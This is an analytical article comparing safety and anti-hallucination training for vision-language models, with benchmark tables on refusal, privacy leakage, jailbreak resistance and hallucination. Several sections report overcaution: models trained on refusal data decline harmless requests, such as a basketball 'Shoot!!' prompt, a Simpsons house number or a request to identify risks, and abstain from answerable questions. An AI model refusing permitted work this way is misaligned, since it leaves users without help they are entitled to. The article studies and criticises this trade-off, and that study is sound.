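| VLGuard | 48.0 | 38.8 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 67.4 |
| SPA-VL | 48.1 | 40.3 | 72.4 | 99.3 | 66.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that remedies for hallucination don't carry over to other failures. The results for contrastive decoding fit that conclusion, since it didn't change the leakage score and worsened the bias score. But RLAIF-V improved the leakage score by 38 points and the bias score by 13, which doesn't fit. It also raised the score for resisting jailbreaks from 37.4 to 56.4, although the paper reports no significant gain in resistance to harmful content. Both truthfulness averages, which RLAIF-V should have improved, fell.

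Despite the fall in truthfulness, RLAIF-V may well have reduced hallucination while making the model worse at other work. It raised the score on basic perception, the task closest to object hallucination, from 66.9 to 74.6. Basic perception is one of four tasks in the "own errors" average, so scores on the other three must have fallen by about seven points on average. Those tasks cover things like reasoning about images and following extra instructions.

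The scores for misleading inputs are also odd, because all eight remedies lowered them by 8 to 13 points, including three that don't change the model's weights. Two of those three, ECSO and ETA, check answers for harm as the model produces them. Both did slightly better than the unchanged model on visual illusions, one of the three tasks in this average. It is hard to see why a harm filter would lower the average by ten points, so the unchanged model's score may come from slightly different test conditions. If it does, these scores are weak evidence of what any remedy did.

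The leakage scores don't have this problem, because contrastive decoding and the new encoder left them almost unchanged. Training against hallucination may have reduced leaks partly through the task that asks for a celebrity's private contact details. A model that has learned not to make things up should reply that it can't tell, which counts as a refusal, so a gain in truthfulness would be scored as a gain in privacy. This can't explain the whole increase in refusals, because the three refusal rates behind the leakage score rose by a combined 114 points and a single task can contribute at most 100.

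### Swapping the refusals

About four fifths of VLGuard's 19-point gain in overall score came from jailbreaking, bias and preference, and privacy leakage, where refusals affect the score most. To test whether the refusals in the data were responsible, Zhang and colleagues replaced VLGuard's 2,000 examples with 2,000 preferred answers from SPA-VL. They kept the same 5,000 ordinary examples and training settings.

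| Score | With VLGuard examples | With SPA-VL examples |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to choose between pictured options | 100% | 4.2% |
| Declining to read out personal data in images | 82.8% | 14.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that use optimised images and text | 99.6% | 57.5% |
| Rejecting stereotyped statements | 91.3% | 76.6% |
| Identifying risks in a picture | 67.3% | 76.8% |

This change was well controlled and had a very large effect. Training on refusals makes the model refuse. The last row shows a drawback, which is that the VLGuard version often began with "I'm sorry" when asked to point out what might be dangerous in a picture, a harmless and useful request.

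The first row is the hardest to interpret. The task offers options as pictures and gives full marks for declining to pick one. If the options are two hobbies, picking one isn't social bias. The rise from 4% to 100% could mean that the model stopped taking sides on divisive questions, or just that it stopped answering.

Retraining on VLGuard's data alone lowered the score for reasoning about images from 61.3 to 50.8. Adding 2,000 ordinary examples raised it to 56.6, and adding 8,000 raised it to 59.1, but using more than 8,000 didn't help further. Resistance to the image-and-text jailbreaks stayed above 99% throughout. Most of the loss in ability was therefore avoidable, at least on this task, but the effect on harmless requests needs a separate test.

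### Why a refusal score needs harmless requests

MultiTrust-X's leakage score rewards blanket refusal, because all the requests behind it are ones that a model should decline. A simple repair is to add harmless requests and average the two success rates:

balanced score = ½ × (share of harmful requests resisted + share of harmless requests answered)

A model that refuses everything scores 50, and so does one that complies with everything.

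In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured both terms for two models that reason before answering, LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. They retrained each on VLGuard and on three sets of safety examples with written-out reasoning: MSR-Align, Think-in-Safety and one from their own method, SGSA. The harmless requests, such as "Shoot!!" with a picture of a basketball game, look risky out of context. The balanced scores below are calculated from their results.

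| | LLaVA-CoT: attacks that succeeded | LLaVA-CoT: harmless requests refused | LLaVA-CoT: balanced score | R1-OneVision: attacks that succeeded | R1-OneVision: harmless requests refused | R1-OneVision: balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.1% | 30.7% | 56 | 60.3% | 33.4% | 53 |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 53 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 57 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% | 64 | 6.1% | 62.0% | 66 |
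| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 63 | 1.3% | 69.5% | 65 |
| SGSA | 1.7% | 55.9% | 71 | 2.6% | 58.7% | 69 |

VLGuard is close to perfect when judged on attacks alone, but LLaVA-CoT gets a slightly worse balanced score with it than with no safety training. The score's equal weights are arbitrary, and a developer who worries more about attacks would give the attack term more weight. The 93% refusal rate comes from deliberately tricky requests, so ordinary users may not meet refusals that often.

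Over-refusal can also look like privacy protection. In one example, the model saw a picture of the Simpsons, a cartoon family, and had to judge whether a question about their house number was safe. The version trained with Think-in-Safety refused, reasoning that safety rules forbid sharing personal data "even if fictional".

General ability tests did not reveal the excessive refusals. After VLGuard training, R1-OneVision refused 85% of the harmless requests, yet its average score on five standard benchmarks rose from 63.1 to 66.0. The whole rise came from VizWizVQA, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Many of those questions can't be answered from the photograph, so a more cautious model probably scores higher on them.

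Yousaf and colleagues used the same training inputs for Think-in-Safety and SGSA, so comparing the two gives some evidence about what causes over-refusal. In Think-in-Safety, a stronger outside model wrote the reasoning and answers. In SGSA, the model being trained wrote its own, first with guidance on the reasoning and then with guidance on the final answer. On LLaVA-CoT, over-refusal was 16 points lower with SGSA than with Think-in-Safety, and no more attacks got through. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend on who writes the refusals as well as how many there are. But SGSA also has the model write its own answers to the safe inputs, without guidance, and those may account for some of the improvement. Even with SGSA, over-refusal stayed far above its level before retraining.

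### Preference training against supervised fine-tuning

SPA-VL contains a preferred and a rejected answer for each request, so developers can use it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. Zhang and colleagues compared the refusal rates that result:

| Request | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's private details, from a photograph | 100% | 100% |
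| Personal data visible in an image | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| Personal data from earlier in the conversation | 100% | 10.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to the rejected answers. This is plausible, since a rejected answer shows the model what to avoid, but the training settings weren't matched. They used an existing DPO model and did the supervised fine-tuning themselves, in one pass with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Lighter training of the supervised model could explain some or all of the gap.

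Settings can have effects of that size. In the experiment that swapped safety data, the model declined 14.1% of requests for personal data in images after supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 SPA-VL answers. Here, the rate was 76.4% after the same kind of training on answers from the same collection. Because two runs of one method differed by 62 points, a 90-point gap between two methods is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

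The right-hand column shows that the same model refused every request for a celebrity's details but almost no request for details from the conversation. Training a model to refuse one route to personal data evidently does not necessarily protect another. The average of the three refusal rates, 62%, is therefore not representative of any of them.

### Reasoning before refusing

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reasoning about the risks in each VLGuard example, which they inserted before the original, unchanged answer. When trained on safety data alone, the model scored 70.0 on basic perception with the reasoning and 66.1 without it, and 55.0 rather than 50.8 on reasoning about images. Adding the reasoning lowered resistance to jailbreaks by about one point at most. The benefit is modest, and keeping the answers the same makes it fairly easy to attribute to the reasoning, although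 the reasoning also gave the model much more text to learn from.

Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment (RESA) builds on this result. One version, RESA-R, also swaps in the FARECLIP encoder after training and has the best overall score of any open model on the benchmark.

| | Own errors | Misleading inputs | Altered images | Privacy awareness | Privacy leakage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
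| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 54.1 | 48.4 | 28.5 | 48.3 | 26.8 | 48.5 |
| RESA, safety data only | 44.7 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 41.4 | 87.9 | 65.3 |
| The same with FARECLIP (RESA-R) | 41.7 | 32.6 | 76.0 | 50.6 | 92.4 | 69.7 |
| RESA with 10,000 ordinary examples | 54.5 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 48.0 | 90.5 | 66.3 |

RESA's record score came from the new encoder rather than the reasoning. Without the encoder, RESA scored 65.3, below plain VLGuard's 67.4, though VLGuard's training mix included ordinary examples. The encoder added 4.4 points, of which 4.2 came from a single sub-aspect, resistance to images that an attacker has altered. The record-setting version also has one of the lowest truthfulness scores in the experiment.

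For most purposes, the model in the last row looks better than the top-scoring one. Its "own errors" average has returned to its starting value, and it keeps almost all of the gain on leakage. Its overall score is more than three points lower because that score gives altered images as much weight as either kind of truthfulness.

After retraining on safety data alone, the model withheld far more personal data, and its leakage score rose by 61 points (higher means less leakage). But its privacy awareness score fell by seven points, so it had not become any better at recognising personal data. Such a model would probably refuse harmless requests too.

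### Training on the images that fooled the model

Training on misleading pictures addresses the errors more directly than refusal training, which changes how a model responds to a request. Augustin and colleagues tried this with PaliGemma, using the photographs that their DASH search had found for it. For each of 380 objects, they took 200 photographs without the object, where the right answer was "No", and 400 with it. They excluded DASH-B benchmark images from the training data and held back one cluster per object for testing.

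After the first attempt at retraining, PaliGemma correctly rejected 77.7% of the images in the held-back clusters. It had rejected none of them before, because the search kept only images it got wrong. Rewording the question had already changed more than a quarter of its answers to such images, so almost any change to the model might have produced some of the improvement.

This version also overlooked more objects that were there. On Objects365, a collection in which objects are often small, its recognition rate fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. Augustin and colleagues suspected the training photographs, which mostly showed the object prominently, and replaced some of them with photographs from Objects365. Recognition then rose to 73.0%, but the score on the held-back clusters dropped to 57.6%. The other results for this second version were:

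| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-B, accuracy | 56.4% | 68.0% |
| DASH-B, absent objects correctly rejected | 26.4% | 45.9% |
| POPE, accuracy | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| Captioning, average score on two benchmarks | 101.0 | 99.2 |
| Question answering, average accuracy on two benchmarks | 70.4% | 69.5% |

The drawbacks of retraining are small, and mixing these images into a broader training programme might reduce them. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the paper gives two figures for PaliGemma's original accuracy on DASH-B, 56.4% and 62.0%. Accuracy on absent objects is the same in both cases, but accuracy on present objects is 86.4% in the first and 97.7% in the second. After retraining, accuracy on present objects was 90.0%. If the lower baseline is correct, the model's ability to tell present from absent objects (d′ in signal detection theory) rose from about 0.5 to 1.2.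 If the higher one is correct, d′ fell from 1.4 to 1.2, and retraining only made the model more likely to say "no".

Other results favour the first reading. On all three standard collections that Augustin and colleagues checked, the retrained model was better at recognising objects that were present, and it also rejected more of the misleading images. A shift towards answering "no" can't alone explain both improvements. However, the held-back clusters covered the same 380 objects as the training data, so a model that has learned not to mistake beads for leopards may still make mistakes with objects outside that list.

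*HII-DPO* (2026) uses training to test a more general cause, the prior that links a scene to its usual objects. Using their photographs with one object covered up, Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer a sentence that mentions only visible objects over one that mentions an absent object. The two descriptions are identical up to that sentence, so the training targets the invented object rather than general style. They report that hallucination fell by as much as 92% compared with the original models, without loss of general ability. This drop is what one would expect if scene priors cause many of the errors.

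### Saying less

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by describing less. Suppose it names ten objects in a photograph, eight real and two invented. If training or a change in decoding makes it stop after the three most obvious objects, all of them real, its hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, but a blind user hears about three real objects instead of eight.

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six remedies that act while a model generates its answer, on three models. When hallucination fell, the models often named fewer objects correctly, covered less of the picture or gave less detail. Gains on hallucination benchmarks didn't reliably extend to finer perception and reasoning, which sometimes got worse. Reporting both the share of real objects that a description mentions and the share of mentioned objects that are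 invented would expose this trade-off, just as testing with harmless requests exposes over-refusal.

Even an instruction to be careful can have this effect. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to abstain if an answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B had answered every question without the instruction. With it, the model abstained on 32% of ordinary questions about photographs from VQAv2 and on 56% of POPE's questions about objects. (The paper prints these as 0.32 and 0.56 per cent, but a sample of 2,000 questions can't produce 0.32%, so they must be fractions.)

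The POPE figure may count some correct answers as abstentions. Gupta and Chakraborty treat "Not visible" as a typical abstention, but it is a correct answer to the half of POPE's questions that concern absent objects. The 32% on VQAv2 is better evidence of lost answers because the questions there are open-ended.

### Do the effects hold in newer models?

LLaVA-1.5-7B dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. Experiments on it can show that a training ingredient affects a failure, as swapping the safety data showed for refusals, but they don't establish how large the effect would be in current commercial models. LLaVA-1.5-7B started with a leakage score of 27, which left a lot of room for improvement, whereas commercial models already have extensive safety training. The published comparisons also give only one score per version, so the 1.4-point difference between VLGuard and SPA-VL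 could be due to chance variation between training runs.

The link between refusal data and over-refusal is better supported, since Yousaf and colleagues found it in two further models. A newer test on Qwen3-VL-8B covers social bias. For *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests, some of which invited social bias. One request in each pair asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or box on the image. For example, a model might decline to say which of two people looks like a criminal, but then draw a box around one of them.

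Across five models, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the request called for a point or box, depending on the kind of harm. Telling the models to be safe didn't close the gap. Retraining Qwen3-VL-8B and a second model on refusals in that format raised their refusal rates for points and boxes by 77 to 95 points on direct harm and social bias, and by 64 to 85 points on a kind of harm left out of the training. Shayegani and colleagues also included harmless requests, with answers from the model itself, and report that over-refusal stayed limited. Refusal of biased requests therefore seems to depend heavily on the form of the training examples, in both a 2025 model and LLaVA-1.5. A model that refuses biased requests may still treat two groups differently in ordinary ones.

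Developers still tend to test remedies on the failure they set out to fix. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, adjust a model's internal numbers when its attention to the image drifts, and they evaluated five 7-billion-parameter models on four hallucination benchmarks. *Defeating Cerberus* (2025) addresses only the leakage of personal data. RLAIF-V and contrastive decoding were both aimed at hallucination, but testing only for hallucination would have missed changes in other scores. RLAIF-V moved the leakage score by 38 points, and contrastive decoding coincided with a ten-point drop in the bias score.
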